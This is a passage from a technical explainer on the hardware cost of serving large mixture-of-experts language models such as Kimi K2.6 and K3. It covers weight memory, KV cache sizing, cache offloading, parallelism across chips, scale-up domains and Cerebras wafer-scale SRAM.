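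Adding users removes most of the advantage. Suppose K3's routed experts are all in ordinary memory and reach one GPU over a PCIe 5.0 connection. Copying the experts for one user's token takes 0.4 seconds, which allows 2.5 tokens per second. A batch of 64 users needs 68% of the experts at each step, or about 990 GB. Copying them takes 15 seconds, so each user waits that long for every token, and the system produces only about 4 tokens per second in total. Offloading can greatly reduce a model's minimum footprint, but it does little to reduce the hardware needed to run many agents.

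### Why developers accept the memory cost

Vankov and colleagues cite scaling research which found that MoE models with 10 to 100 times as many parameters as dense models can be more accurate for a similar amount of training computation.

Mixture-of-experts models save a large amount of computation in training. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token of text. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, which by this rule took roughly 10^25 operations. A dense model with 1.6 trillion parameters would have taken 33 times as many operations to train on the same text.

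The same trade-off applies when the model is in use. The table compares K3 with two hypothetical dense models, both stored at 4.25 bits per weight.

| Model | Memory for weights | Operations per token |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, 104 billion parameters | 55 GB | 0.2 trillion |
| Kimi K3 | 1,561 GB | 0.2 trillion |
| Dense, 2.8 trillion parameters | about 1,480 GB | 5.6 trillion |

The smaller dense model does as much arithmetic per token as K3 and fits on one H100, but it has far less room for what it learns in training. A dense model as capable as K3 would probably be between the two in size, and would need more arithmetic per token than K3. Meta's Llama 3.1, a dense model with 405 billion parameters, is about one-seventh of K3's size but takes almost four times as much arithmetic per token.

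Judging by DeepSeek's own tests, extra parameters seem to help most with remembering facts. Before the final stages of training, the larger V4-Pro scored 55.2 on a test of factual recall and V4-Flash scored 30.1. On BigBench Hard, a set of reasoning problems, they scored 87.5 and 86.9. V4-Pro also has almost four times as many active parameters as V4-Flash, so the additional experts may not account for all of the improvement.

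Moonshot reports about a 2.5-fold gain in scaling efficiency from K2 to K3. According to Neurohive, this means K3 reaches the same accuracy at predicting text with about 2.5 times less training computation. The gain reflects changes to attention and the training method as well as the larger pool of experts.

The extra memory is reasonable for a company with many customers, because all the users in a batch share it. Someone who runs K3 for a single agent needs the same 1.56 TB but gets much less use out of it.

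## Memory used by many agents with long contexts

In the earlier example of 8,000-token requests, the users' KV caches needed fairly little memory compared with the shared weights. A coding agent that has spent an hour reading files and running tests can easily have a context of 100,000 tokens, and the caches for a few hundred such agents take up more memory than the model itself.

### What the cache stores

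In each attention step, the model computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the newest token's query with the keys of all the earlier tokens to give each earlier token a score. It then adds up the tokens' values, giving more weight to those with higher scores. This lets the model use information from the first page of a document when it writes the last line of a summary.

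The software can discard a query right after this step, but processing every later token requires the keys and values. These never change, because they depend only on their own token and the text before it. The chips therefore keep them in the KV cache and add a new set for each token, whether it came from the user, a tool or the model.

Two agents usually can't share a cache, because a token's keys and values depend on the tokens before it. For example, the word "bank" has different keys and values in a note about a river than in a note about a loan. But if two contexts begin with exactly the same tokens, the agents can share the cache for those tokens.

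### Cache size in three models

Each attention layer has many heads, which compare tokens in different ways. Originally, every head had its own keys and values. In grouped-query attention, several heads share one set. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, gives the size of the resulting cache:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number.

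The 2 is there because the cache holds both keys and values. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers. In each layer, 128 query heads share 8 sets of keys and values, with 128 numbers per key or value. At 16 bits, that comes to

2 × 126 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 516,096 bytes,

or about 516 KB per token. A single agent with 128,000 tokens of context needs 66 GB, which is most of an H100's memory.

Kimi K2.6 uses multi-head latent attention (MLA). For each token, every layer stores one compressed list of numbers that stands in for the keys and values of all its heads, so the formula becomes

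bytes per token = layers × numbers stored per layer × bytes per number.

According to its settings file on Hugging Face, Kimi K2.5 has 61 layers, each of which stores 512 compressed numbers per token and 64 more that encode the token's position. K2.6 has the same architecture. At 8 bits per number, the cache takes 61 × 576 × 1 = 35,136 bytes per token, or about 35 KB, which agrees with Gradient Updates' figure of 280 MB for 8,000 tokens.

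If K2.6 kept separate keys and values for each of its 64 heads, it would need about 1 MB per token at the same precision, 28 times as much. Gradient Updates estimates that the compression roughly triples the arithmetic in attention during decode, because the chips work directly with the compressed lists, which are longer than an ordinary key. The memory saving is usually worth the extra arithmetic, since the arithmetic units spend much of decode waiting for data anyway.

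Kimi K3 has a growing cache in only 24 of its 93 layers. According to Kimi, the other 69 use Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), a type of linear attention. Each head in a KDA layer has a fixed-size table of numbers that the chips update with every token. The table combines information from many tokens, so exact details can be lost, but the 24 MLA layers still let the model look them up from earlier in the context.

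Those 24 layers need 24 × 576 = 13,824 bytes per token at 8 bits, or about 14 KB. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026), an account of getting the model to run in SGLang, gives about 27 KB at 16 bits, which matches. The fixed part is much larger. Kimi's settings specify 96 heads per KDA layer with 128 numbers per dimension, and SGLang stores each number in 4 bytes:

69 × 96 × 128 × 128 × 4 ≈ 434 MB per agent.

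This also fits LMSYS' figure of 54 MB on each of eight chips.

K3 uses more memory per agent than K2.6 for contexts below about 20,000 tokens, because even a new agent needs the full 434 MB, but it uses less for longer contexts. The table compares the three models at 128,000 tokens, with 16-bit weights and caches for Llama and 8-bit caches for the Kimi models. The last column is for a GB200 NVL72 rack, which has about 13.4 TB of HBM, and ignores all overheads.

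| Model | Growing cache per token | Fixed state per agent | Total per agent at 128,000 tokens | Agents whose caches equal the weights | Agents per rack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 516 KB | None | 66 GB | 12 | 190 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 35 KB | None | 4.5 GB | 132 | 2,850 |
| Kimi K3 | 14 KB | 434 MB | 2.2 GB | 709 | 5,370 |

K3's weights take up more than twice as much memory as K2.6's, yet a rack can hold almost twice as many K3 agents. When many agents have long contexts, the design of the attention layers can matter more than the number of parameters.

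The figure for K3 is optimistic, though. LMSYS says that SGLang reserves at least four slots of 434 MB for each running agent so it can save snapshots of the state and return to them later. This raises the total at 128,000 tokens to about 3.5 GB and lowers the number of agents per rack to about 3,400.

### How many agents a rack can hold in practice

The calculation for K2.6 is

(13,392 GB − 595 GB) ÷ 4.5 GB ≈ 2,850 agents.

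If the operator limits the software to 90% of each chip's memory, the number drops to about 2,550. Some of the memory within that limit is also wasted. Older serving programs reserved space for the longest answer a user might get, and Singh cites measurements in which this left 60% to 80% of cache memory unused. Current programs assign space in small blocks as the context grows, which reduces the waste to less than 4%. *Minima-KV* (2026) lists other overheads that the formulas leave out, such as scale factors for compressed caches and temporary workspace.

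Storing several copies of the same cache would take far more memory. Tensor parallelism, a common way to divide a model among chips, gives each chip some of the attention heads in every layer. With latent attention, all the heads use the same compressed list, so every chip stores a full copy of every agent's cache. If an operator split K2.6 across all 72 chips this way, the rack would have room for only about 35 agents.

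One solution is to divide each context among the chips by position, so that each chip stores only some of the tokens. LMSYS tested this with K3 on eight GB300 chips, using recorded sessions of coding agents. Cache capacity rose from 1.5 million tokens to 12.2 million, enough for about 95 agents with 128,000 tokens each. Throughput collapsed at 16 simultaneous sessions when every chip held full copies, but with divided contexts it kept rising up to 48 sessions, where it reached 541 tokens per second in total. Dividing the contexts requires an extra exchange of data between the chips in every MLA layer.

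Another option is to assign each agent to a single chip. Every chip then needs its own copy of the attention weights, which would be about 12 GB based on K2.6's dimensions. That would reduce the number of agents per rack from 2,550 to about 2,350.

A full rack would also be slow. The chips have to read all 13.4 TB to produce one token for each of 2,850 agents. This takes about 83 milliseconds, given the memory efficiency that Gradient Updates found in practice and its 5-millisecond delay, so each agent gets 12 tokens per second. Speculative decoding might triple that to 36, just above the 35 that the analysts assume users expect.

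The earlier limits for K2.6 (870 users with 8,000 input tokens, or 130 with 25,000) are lower because they assume the rack processes every request's input from scratch. An agent that keeps its cache between steps only needs prefill for the new tokens.

Long contexts also raise the earlier estimate of nine racks for 100,000 agents. If each agent has 128,000 tokens of context, their caches take up 450 TB and need 35 to 43 racks, depending on which of the overheads above apply.

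### When caches outweigh weights

K2.6's caches take up as much memory as its weights once they hold

595 GB ÷ 35,136 bytes ≈ 16.9 million tokens.

This could be 132 agents with 128,000 tokens each, or about 2,100 with 8,000 each. Roughly the same threshold applies to reading time, because each decode step reads every active agent's cache once and, with 132 agents, about 94% of the experts. Singh calculates that Llama 3.1 405B, serving a batch of 128 users, reaches this point at only 12,300 tokens per user.

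Beyond the threshold, bigger batches do less to reduce the data read per token, because the chips spend most of their reading time on private caches. With 132 agents, each with 128,000 tokens of context, K2.6 reads about 9.0 GB per token it produces. With 2,850 agents it still reads 4.7 GB, so a twentyfold increase in agents doesn't quite halve the reading per token.

### Sharing the start of a context

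Many agents start from the same material, such as instructions, a list of tools or a body of code. The software can store the cache for this shared beginning, or prefix, once. vLLM (2026) describes how its program splits the cache into blocks of tokens and gives each block an identifier, so it can find blocks that match a new request.

A cache can be reused only where the new prompt exactly matches the old one from the start. *KV-LTM* (Kfir and Kfir, 2026) sets out the conditions under which a reused cache is mathematically equivalent to a fresh one, including identical weights and identical tokens in the same positions. Changing the date in the first line of a prompt invalidates the cache for everything after it, so developers have a reason to put changeable material at the end of the prompt.

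Agents working on the same project can save a lot of memory by sharing the cache for the context they have in common. Moonshot advertises that K2.6 can coordinate up to 300 sub-agents. Suppose they all start with the same 100,000 tokens of code and documentation, and each then adds 28,000 more. Separate caches would take up about 1,350 GB, but storing the shared prefix once would reduce the total to about 300 GB.

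Reusing a prefix also saves time, because the chips can skip prefill for that part. Moonshot reports that more than 90% of input tokens in coding work on its own service are already cached, and it charges $0.30 per million for them, compared with $3.00 for new ones. Much of this reuse probably comes from agents returning to their own earlier context, so the 90% figure is better evidence of computation saved than of memory shared between agents.

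Sharing is harder with K3 because the software can't recover an earlier KDA state from a later one. It has to save a copy at each point in the text where another request might start. Each copy takes 434 MB, as much as the growing part of the cache for 31,000 tokens. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) explains that the program saves a copy at the end of each prompt, where an agent's next step is likely to resume, and can also save one at regular intervals, such as every 32,000 tokens. If a new request branches off between two saved points, the chips must reprocess the tokens from the earlier point to the branch. Each running agent also needs its own copy of the state to update, even if its whole context so far is shared.

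### Keeping or reading fewer tokens

Sparse attention lets each new token skip most earlier tokens, but some forms speed up decoding without saving any memory. *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026) describes models with an indexer, a small extra component that picks which blocks of the cache the main attention step will read. The software has to keep every block because the next token may need different ones. Singh notes that this type of selection reduces memory traffic but not the capacity required.

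It could still make a crowded rack much faster. If K2.6 read only a tenth of each cache per token, the 2,850 agents in the earlier example would each get about 60 tokens per second instead of 12, ignoring the indexer's work.

Other designs do discard old tokens. *ZGCM-1* (2026) presents a small model in which 27 of the 32 layers keep only the last 128 tokens. The other five keep every token, and the model relies on them for all information from further back. The developers calculate that this shrinks the cache for a context of 256,000 tokens from 32 GiB to 5 GiB.

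A method called SnapKV can also delete parts of the cache in a model that wasn't designed for it. It uses attention scores from the end of the prompt to decide which tokens to keep. According to Singh, keeping about a quarter of the tokens gives nearly the same accuracy on collections of long-context tests. The same reduction would shrink a K2.6 agent's cache from 4.5 GB to 1.1 GB.

This type of deletion adds no delay and usually speeds up decode, but it seems risky for agents. The software deletes data before anyone knows what the agent will need, and a line in an error message may become important only fifty steps later. Singh warns that accuracy can fall abruptly on tasks that depend on details anywhere in the text, and Kfir and Kfir note that these methods do worse when a conversation continues over several turns.

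### Moving idle caches out of HBM

Agents spend a lot of time waiting for tools to finish tasks such as running a test suite or loading a web page. The model produces nothing for an agent while it waits, so the chips don't read its cache. *TripleKV* (2026) reports that a cache can sit idle in GPU memory for 100 seconds or more during a tool call. The software can move the cache to the computer's ordinary memory or to a solid-state drive (SSD) and bring it back when the tool finishes.

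For a K2.6 agent with 128,000 tokens, the options compare as follows:

- Over a PCIe 5.0 connection at 64 GB per second, the 4.5 GB cache takes about 0.07 seconds to return from ordinary memory.
- From an SSD that reads 7 GB per second, it takes about 0.64 seconds.
- If the software has deleted the cache, rebuilding it takes about 29 quadrillion operations, or roughly ten seconds of work for one B200 at 65% of its advertised 8-bit speed.

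These delays occur once per tool call and are short compared with a call of a minute or more. But while an agent is producing text, the chips use its cache for every token. If 100 active agents kept their caches in ordinary memory and shared one PCIe connection, each would wait about seven seconds per token.

Loading an agent's cache before it is needed can hide much of the remaining delay. *TripleKV* predicts when each tool call will end and starts moving the cache from the SSD to ordinary memory before then. *Ask the Tool, Don't Guess* (2026) has tools report their progress while they run, so the software need not rely on a prediction made at the start. This cut the 90th-percentile wait for the first token after a tool call by about 21%. In *Agent Memory Below the Prompt* (2026), a study of small devices, one agent's cache loads from disk in about half a second while another agent spends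 one to three seconds producing text. The researchers have not yet measured how much of the delay this hides with many agents.

Moving an agent's cache out of GPU memory may not be worthwhile during very short tool calls. *SAGA* (2026) keeps a paused agent's cache there for a limited time, based on how long calls to the same tool usually take. By default, the limit is long enough to cover 95% of those calls, and the system shortens it when memory starts to run low.

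The cheaper memory also has to be big enough. *EfficientAgent* (2026) replayed the work of coding agents on eight Nvidia H20 GPUs, with ordinary memory as a second level for the cache. Agents needed 97.3% of the cache added in one call for their next call, but by then the system had deleted 79.2% of the pieces it had moved to ordinary memory because other agents had filled the space. The GPUs had to compute those pieces again. Without the second level, halving the number of agents working at once made all the tasks finish sooner.

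A tested configuration in vLLM's instructions for K2.6 uses four B300s and sets aside 1,199 GiB of ordinary memory for caches. That is enough for 286 agents with 128,000 tokens each if the software stores every cache only once. The four chips' own memory has room for about 100 such agents after loading the weights.

If agents alternate between 20 seconds of producing text and 60 seconds of waiting, a rack with room for 2,850 active agents could serve 11,400, as long as it had somewhere to store 38 TB of idle caches. Semiconductor Engineering's *AI Inference Needs A Mix-And-Match Memory Strategy* says that Nvidia's Vera processor supports up to 1.5 TB of ordinary memory, so 26 of them could hold the caches. About 140 caches would have to return to the GPUs every second, which would use roughly the capacity of ten PCIe 5.0 connections.

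An agent that will be inactive for hours doesn't need a stored cache, because any installation with the same weights can rebuild it from the text of the agent's context. Kfir and Kfir estimate that a user who exchanges 30,000 tokens a day with an assistant produces about 49 MB of text in a year, while the caches for the same text would fill between 0.34 and 3.6 TB, depending on the model. At the same number of bytes per token, a K2.6 agent's full context of 128,000 tokens is about 0.6 MB of text. An ordinary laptop could store hundreds of thousands of paused agents this way, so HBM limits only the number of agents that can work at the same time.

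## Why large models are served from racks and pods of linked chips

A single server with eight B300s can hold Kimi K3, yet Moonshot recommends running it on 64 or more accelerators. The extra chips mostly add speed, since 72 chips can read one set of weights nine times as fast as eight can. But chips that share a model this way must exchange intermediate results more than a hundred times per token, and slow links would cancel the gain.

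### Splitting a model among chips

Engineers have three main ways to divide a model, and they often combine them.

Tensor parallelism divides the arithmetic inside each layer across chips. Most of that arithmetic is long sums of products, and two chips can share a sum. Suppose one output of a layer is 2 × 1 + 1 × 5 + 3 × 2 + 4 × 3 = 25. The first chip stores the weights 2 and 1 and gets 7. The second stores the weights 3 and 4 and gets 18. They exchange these partial results and add them, so both chips have 25. In a real model, each chip holds a slice of every weight matrix and computes partial results for thousands of outputs at once. The chips normally add up their results twice per layer, once after attention and once after the feed-forward network.

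These sums create a lot of traffic between chips. Kimi K2.6 represents each token as a list of 7,168 numbers, or about 14 KB at 16 bits per number. With a standard method for adding such lists across eight chips, each chip sends about 25 KB per sum. The model's 61 layers need 122 sums, so each chip sends about 3 MB for each token in the batch. With a batch of 256 tokens, each chip sends about 780 MB per decode step.

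Whether this is a problem depends on how fast the links are. In Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, the B300 and the GB200, each GPU can send 900 GB per second over NVLink, Nvidia's short-range connection between GPUs, but only 100 GB per second through its network card (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *One-Sided Expert-Parallel All-to-All for Mixture-of-Experts Inference over NVLink*). The 780 MB would take 0.9 milliseconds over NVLink, or 7.8 milliseconds through the network cards if the eight chips sat in separate servers. Eight B300s need about 9.3 milliseconds to read K2.6's weights at the advertised memory speed, so the slower links could nearly double the length of a step.

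Expert parallelism works only for mixture-of-experts models. Each chip holds some of the experts in every layer. With 64 chips, for example, each would hold 14 of K3's 896 routed experts per layer. After the router chooses a token's experts, the software sends the token to the chips that hold them (dispatch). Those chips send back their results, and the original chip adds them up (combine). Operators usually also have each chip handle attention for its own share of the conversations, which avoids the duplicate KV caches that tensor parallelism creates in models with latent attention.

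The traffic is again heavy. In Li and colleagues' tests with K3, each copy of a token was 3.8 KB on the way to the experts and 7.2 KB on the way back. On 64 chips, a token may have to be sent to 16 others in each of 92 layers, which adds up to about 16 MB. If every chip handles 128 tokens at a time, it sends about 2.1 GB per step. NVLink can carry that in 2.3 milliseconds. The network cards would need 21 milliseconds, but a step can take at most 20 milliseconds if each user is to receive 50 tokens per second. Some software sends one copy of a token to each server and forwards it to the right chips from there. This would cut the network traffic in this example roughly in half, but the transfers would still take up about half of the step.

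Short delays add up too, because a layer can't start until the previous layer's data exchange is finished. Inside an NVLink domain, a GPU can write directly into another GPU's memory. Between servers, it has to submit a request to the network card. Li and colleagues point out that this is efficient only for messages of kilobytes or more. An extra delay of 10 microseconds per layer would lengthen each of K3's decode steps by almost a millisecond.

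Pipeline parallelism, which gives each group of chips a run of whole layers, needs much less communication. One server might hold K2.6's first 31 layers and a second the other 30. The first server sends each token's 7,168 numbers to the second only once per step, so a batch of 256 tokens produces less than 4 MB of traffic, which even the network card can send in 0.04 milliseconds.

The drawback is that every token has to go through the servers in turn. With eight B300s per server, each server reads its half of the weights in a little under 5 milliseconds, so a token takes 9.3 milliseconds, the same as on one server. A tensor or expert split would let all 16 chips read at the same time and finish in half the time. The pipeline still doubles the available memory, and it can double throughput if the operator keeps two batches moving so that neither server is idle.

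A large installation can therefore use expert or tensor parallelism among chips with fast links and pipeline parallelism across the slower network.

### Scale-up domains, shipped and announced

A scale-up domain is a group of chips connected by fast links. *Mixture-of-Kittens* (Sul, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares the links in the newest domains to one large memory system, since any chip can reach another's HBM in a single hop. For years the standard domain was an eight-chip server. Nvidia's NVL72 racks extended the same kind of link to 72 chips, and other manufacturers have built much larger domains.

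| Scale-up domain | Chips | Pooled HBM | Link speed per chip | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 server | 8 | 2.3 TB | 1.8 TB/s | Shipping |
| Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | 72 | 13.4 TB | 1.8 TB/s | Shipping |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | 20.7 TB | 3 TB/s | Shipping |
| Amazon Trn3 UltraServer | 144 | 20.7 TB | 2 TB/s | Available to rent |
| Huawei CloudMatrix384 | 384 | 49 TB | 0.8 TB/s | In use |
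| Google Ironwood pod | 9,216 | 1.8 PB | 1.2 TB/s | Available to rent |
| Google TPU 8t pod | 9,600 | 2 PB | 2.4 TB/s | Announced |
| Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD | 8,192 | 1.2 PB | 2 TB/s | Rollout planned for this quarter |

Manufacturers usually quote link speeds for both directions combined, so the 1.8 TB per second for Nvidia's B300 server equals the 900 GB per second each way used above. A petabyte (PB) is 1,000 terabytes.

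Vera Rubin is Nvidia's current generation, and Nvidia says it is in full production and shipping. Its rack has the same number of GPUs as the GB200 rack, but total memory speed has risen from 576 to 1,400 TB per second. The speed of the links between chips has improved less. Nvidia now gives a combined link speed of 216 TB per second for the rack, although its datasheet lists 260. The datasheet also lists Rubin servers in the older eight-chip format. Sul and colleagues note that Nvidia's roadmap includes domains of 144, 576 and 1,152 chips.

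Amazon's domain is called UltraServer. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Trn3 Architecture* describes versions with 64 and 144 Trainium3 chips, which customers have been able to rent since December 2025 (Amazon, *Trainium3 UltraServers now available*, 2025). Earlier Trainium systems used a torus, a grid in which each chip has direct links only to its neighbors. The new ones have switches that let any chip reach any other, which suits expert parallelism because a token's experts may be on any chip.

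Trainium4 is due in 2027, according to Dotson's *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference* (2026). 智东西's *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026), a Chinese report from Amazon's annual conference, puts the launch in the second half of the year and the domain size at up to 1,152 chips.

Google's TPU pods are the largest domains that outside customers can use today. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* lists Ironwood, the seventh generation, as generally available and all four eighth-generation systems as coming soon. One of these is the TPU 8t, a training chip whose pods have 9,600 chips and two petabytes of shared memory, according to Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs*. StorageReview's *Google announces TPU 8t Sunfish and TPU 8i Zebrafish* lists a smaller domain for the TPU 8i, the inference version, with 1,152 chips of 288 GB each, or about 332 TB in total.

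Huawei's CloudMatrix384 links 384 of its Ascend chips, each made of two processor dies. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes an extreme form of expert parallelism on this system, in which 320 dies each hold one of DeepSeek-R1's experts per layer. R1 has only 256 routed experts per layer, so the other 64 dies must hold shared experts or duplicates. Splitting the model this finely gives each expert the full memory speed of a die but requires sending tokens to more dies.

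Huawei (2026) says that its next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, connects up to 8,192 chips. Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* (2025) lists 144 GB of memory per chip. Techzine's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperPoD for AI infrastructure* reported that Huawei planned to release the system commercially in the fourth quarter of 2026. Huawei intends to follow the Atlas 950 a year later with a system of 15,488 chips, according to RCR Wireless News' *Huawei unveils new offering for AI infra at Shanghai event*.

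Connections between chips are much slower outside a domain than inside it. ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps* gives the TPU 8t 19.2 terabits per second per chip inside the pod and 0.4 outside it, a ratio of 48. AWS's figures for the 144-chip UltraServer work out to roughly 2,000 GB per second per chip inside the server and about 25 outside it. For Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the ratio is only nine.

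An Ironwood pod has enough memory for about a thousand copies of Kimi K3, so the size of a pod is a poor guide to what one model needs. Google rents the pod out in smaller pieces, called slices. The full pod is more useful for training, where thousands of chips work on the same model.

### What a rack gains over separate servers

Gradient Updates' model of K2.6 on a GB200 rack provides a way to estimate the benefit of a larger domain. In that model, the ideal rack's output rises from about 95,000 tokens per second with 87 users to a peak of over 600,000 with about 870 users.

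For *B* users who each send 8,000 tokens and receive 1,000, the arithmetic takes about 1.3*B* milliseconds, mostly for prefill. That equals the 868 + 0.5*B* milliseconds for moving the data when *B* is about 1,100, which would be the peak. The analysts' full calculation, which also allows for attention work that overlaps less with the rest, gives 870 users.

Before the analysts fitted the model to benchmark runs, it overestimated the runs' speed by a factor of five on average, though by less in runs with high throughput. Even the largest runs used far fewer chips than the 72 in a full rack, so Gradient Updates' corrected peak of 400,000 tokens per second is an extrapolation. Communication among all 72 chips could be slower than the fit implies.

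The table compares one 72-chip rack with nine servers that each hold eight of the same chips. It assumes that 870 people are using K2.6 with contexts of about 8,500 tokens. The rack stores one copy of the model for all of them, while each server stores its own copy for about 97 users. The calculations use the 30% memory efficiency and 5-millisecond delay from the fit, and leave out speculative decoding.

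| | One 72-chip rack | Nine 8-chip servers |
|---|---|---|
| Stored models | 1 | 9 |
| Time to read the weights | 2.9 ms | 26.0 ms |
| Time to read the caches | 1.4 ms | 1.4 ms |
| Fixed delay | 5.0 ms | 5.0 ms |
| Total per step | 9.3 ms | 32.4 ms |
| Tokens per second for each user | 108 | 31 |
| Tokens per second in total | 94,000 | 27,000 |

The rack produces about 3.5 times as much with the same number of chips. The corrected ratio is closer to three, because a batch of 97 users needs only about 87% of the experts.

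With about 3,400 users, the servers would match the rack's total output of 94,000 tokens per second, because each reading of the weights would serve more people. But each user would then get only 27 tokens per second. An operator with many customers who can wait, such as one that processes documents overnight, has much less reason to pay for a rack than one that sells fast responses to programmers.

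Storing one shared copy of the model also frees memory for agents. Nine copies of K3 on 72 B300s take up 14 TB of the chips' 20.7 TB and leave room for about 3,000 agents with contexts of 128,000 tokens. A single copy leaves room for about 8,700.

### Faster communication between experts

The 5-millisecond delay in the fit is longer than the 2.9 milliseconds the rack takes to read the weights, so shortening the delay can matter more than speeding up memory. The delay includes communication between chips, the time needed to start each piece of work, and imbalances between experts.

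Li and colleagues, who work at Nvidia, tried to reduce the time spent on communication. When each chip has only a few tokens to send, the data would take less than a microsecond to cross NVLink, but a round trip through dispatch and combine takes tens of microseconds, most of it spent on coordination. In common designs, the receiving chip has to copy or regroup the incoming data before its experts can use it. Some programs also exchange counts of the tokens to expect.

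In the new method, each chip has a reserved area in every other chip's memory. The sender's router determines where its tokens should go, so the sender writes them there without first sending a request. For small batches, the receiver fills each slot beforehand with a marker value that real data never contains. When every part of the slot has changed, the token has arrived, so no separate signal is needed. For large batches, where checking every slot would take too long, the sender instead sets a flag after sending all its tokens.

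On eight B300 chips, dispatch and combine ran 1.2 to 3.0 times as fast as with DeepEP, a widely used communication library, with the largest gains for small batches. With one token per chip, a whole expert layer of Kimi K3 took 42 microseconds instead of 100. If all 92 expert layers took that long, they would add up to 3.9 milliseconds per token instead of 9.2. For batches of 256 or more tokens per chip, MegaMoE, a rival program, was faster because it computes while data is still moving.

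Another test, on a GB200 rack, varied how many chips share the experts. It spread one layer of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a model with 384 experts per layer, over 8 chips and then 64, keeping the number of tokens per chip the same.

| Tokens per chip | Layer time on 8 chips | Layer time on 64 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 µs | 37 µs |
| 16 | 66 µs | 49 µs |
| 128 | 182 µs | 103 µs |

At 128 tokens per chip, each chip in the larger group does almost 1.8 times as much work, because it holds six experts instead of 48 and so reads fewer weights. With one token per chip there is no gain, because each chip reads about six experts' weights with either group size. MegaMoE's time fell even more, from 179 to 87 microseconds, so the benefit doesn't depend on Nvidia's new method.

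These tests measured single layers, and the researchers spread the tokens evenly over the experts. When they made some experts much more popular than others, the busiest chip had up to 1.9 times its normal share of the work, and the expert arithmetic slowed by 50% to 70% in large batches. An operator can reduce the imbalance by storing extra copies of popular experts, but the copies use some of the memory that the larger group saved.

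Software designed for smaller domains can waste much of the hardware's advantage. Sul and colleagues found this in training, which involves the same exchanges between experts. On NVL72 racks, a simple program built from standard components beat all the specialized alternatives in nearly half the configurations they tried. Their own program, designed for these racks, raised training throughput by 41% on 512 GPUs. They expect communication to become a greater constraint with Vera Rubin, which has 3.5 times the 8-bit arithmetic speed of the GB300 but only 1.67 times the link speed.

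### Which models need more than one server

Today's largest open models do not need a rack of linked chips. Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K3 each fit on one server with eight B300s, where fast links connect all the chips. For these models, a larger domain mainly lowers the cost per token and shortens the wait.

A server with 288 GB per chip has room for about 3.9 trillion parameters at 4.25 bits each, with 10% of its memory set aside. Rubin chips also have 288 GB, so the new generation has not raised this limit. A larger model would need more than one server unless someone compressed it or moved some of its experts to slower memory.

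Nvidia bases one of its training projections for Vera Rubin on a mixture-of-experts model with 10 trillion parameters. Even a model of that size would not need a rack. At 4.25 bits per parameter, its weights would take up 5.3 TB, which would fit on 21 of a rack's 72 chips or on three eight-chip servers. Each server could hold a third of the layers, and the servers could pass tokens from one to the next over an ordinary data center network.

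Three servers would run the model much more slowly than a full rack. Assuming the same 30% memory efficiency and 5-millisecond delay as before, a full Vera Rubin rack with a large batch could give each user about 57 tokens per second before speculative decoding. Three servers with the same kind of chip would give about eight. Few customers would pay for such a slow service, but someone who only wanted the model to run could accept it.

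## Chips designed for inference and the space they need

On May 6, 2026, the independent benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measured Kimi K2.6 at 981 tokens per second for a single user on hardware from the chipmaker Cerebras. The fastest GPU service was less than a sixth as fast, according to Cerebras (2026). Three B300 GPUs can hold K2.6's weights, but the Cerebras installation used about 20 chips, each the size of a dinner plate. These chips are fast partly because they keep the weights in a different kind of memory, which takes up far more silicon.

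### Why memory on the chip is fast but small

HBM is a form of DRAM, which stores each bit as a charge in a capacitor paired with one transistor. The cells are small, and manufacturers stack the memory chips to fit in more of them. But the stacks sit beside the processor, and the connections between the two limit how fast data can move. Static RAM (SRAM) usually takes six transistors per bit and is part of the processor, so thousands of small blocks of it can send data to the arithmetic units next to them at the same time.

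A typical large processor has hundreds of megabytes of SRAM, according to *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026). Most chipmakers cut each silicon wafer into many chips, but Cerebras leaves the wafer whole, which gives its Wafer-Scale Engine 3 (WSE-3) room for 44 GB of SRAM. This SRAM can deliver 21,000 TB per second, about 2,600 times as much as the HBM of a B300. But the B300's HBM has 6.5 times the capacity, with 36 GB in each of its eight stacks.

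At six transistors per bit, storing 44 GB takes about 2.1 trillion transistors. The whole wafer has 4 trillion, according to The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system*, so about half of the wafer's transistors only store data.

With SRAM, a chip can work efficiently without large batches. A byte holds two 4-bit weights, and using both for one token takes four operations. A B300's arithmetic units could do about 1,700 operations in the time the chip needs to read one byte from HBM, so they stay busy only if about 420 tokens use the same weights. Xie and colleagues calculate that the WSE-3 can do only 0.74 operations per byte it reads, so a single user's token is enough to keep it busy.

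The wafer is less impressive at serving many people. Its total arithmetic speed at 16 bits is about the same as a single GB300 GPU's at 4 bits.

Cerebras can't easily add more SRAM. Its first wafer had 18 GB, the second 40 GB and the third 44 GB. The last increase was small because SRAM cells have almost stopped shrinking, while the transistors used for arithmetic still get smaller with new manufacturing processes. Xie and colleagues expect almost no further shrinkage, so to add memory Cerebras would have to give up arithmetic units or bond a second wafer of memory to the first. Futurum Group's *Cerebras CS-4 Makes the Rack the New Chip* reports that the company's latest system, the CS-4, uses a faster version of the same chip, still with 44 GB per wafer.

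### Kimi K2.6 on about 20 wafers

VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* (2026) reports that K2.6 runs on approximately 20 CS-3 systems, each of which contains one wafer. The weights alone need fewer:

595 GB ÷ 44 GB ≈ 13.5, or 14 wafers.

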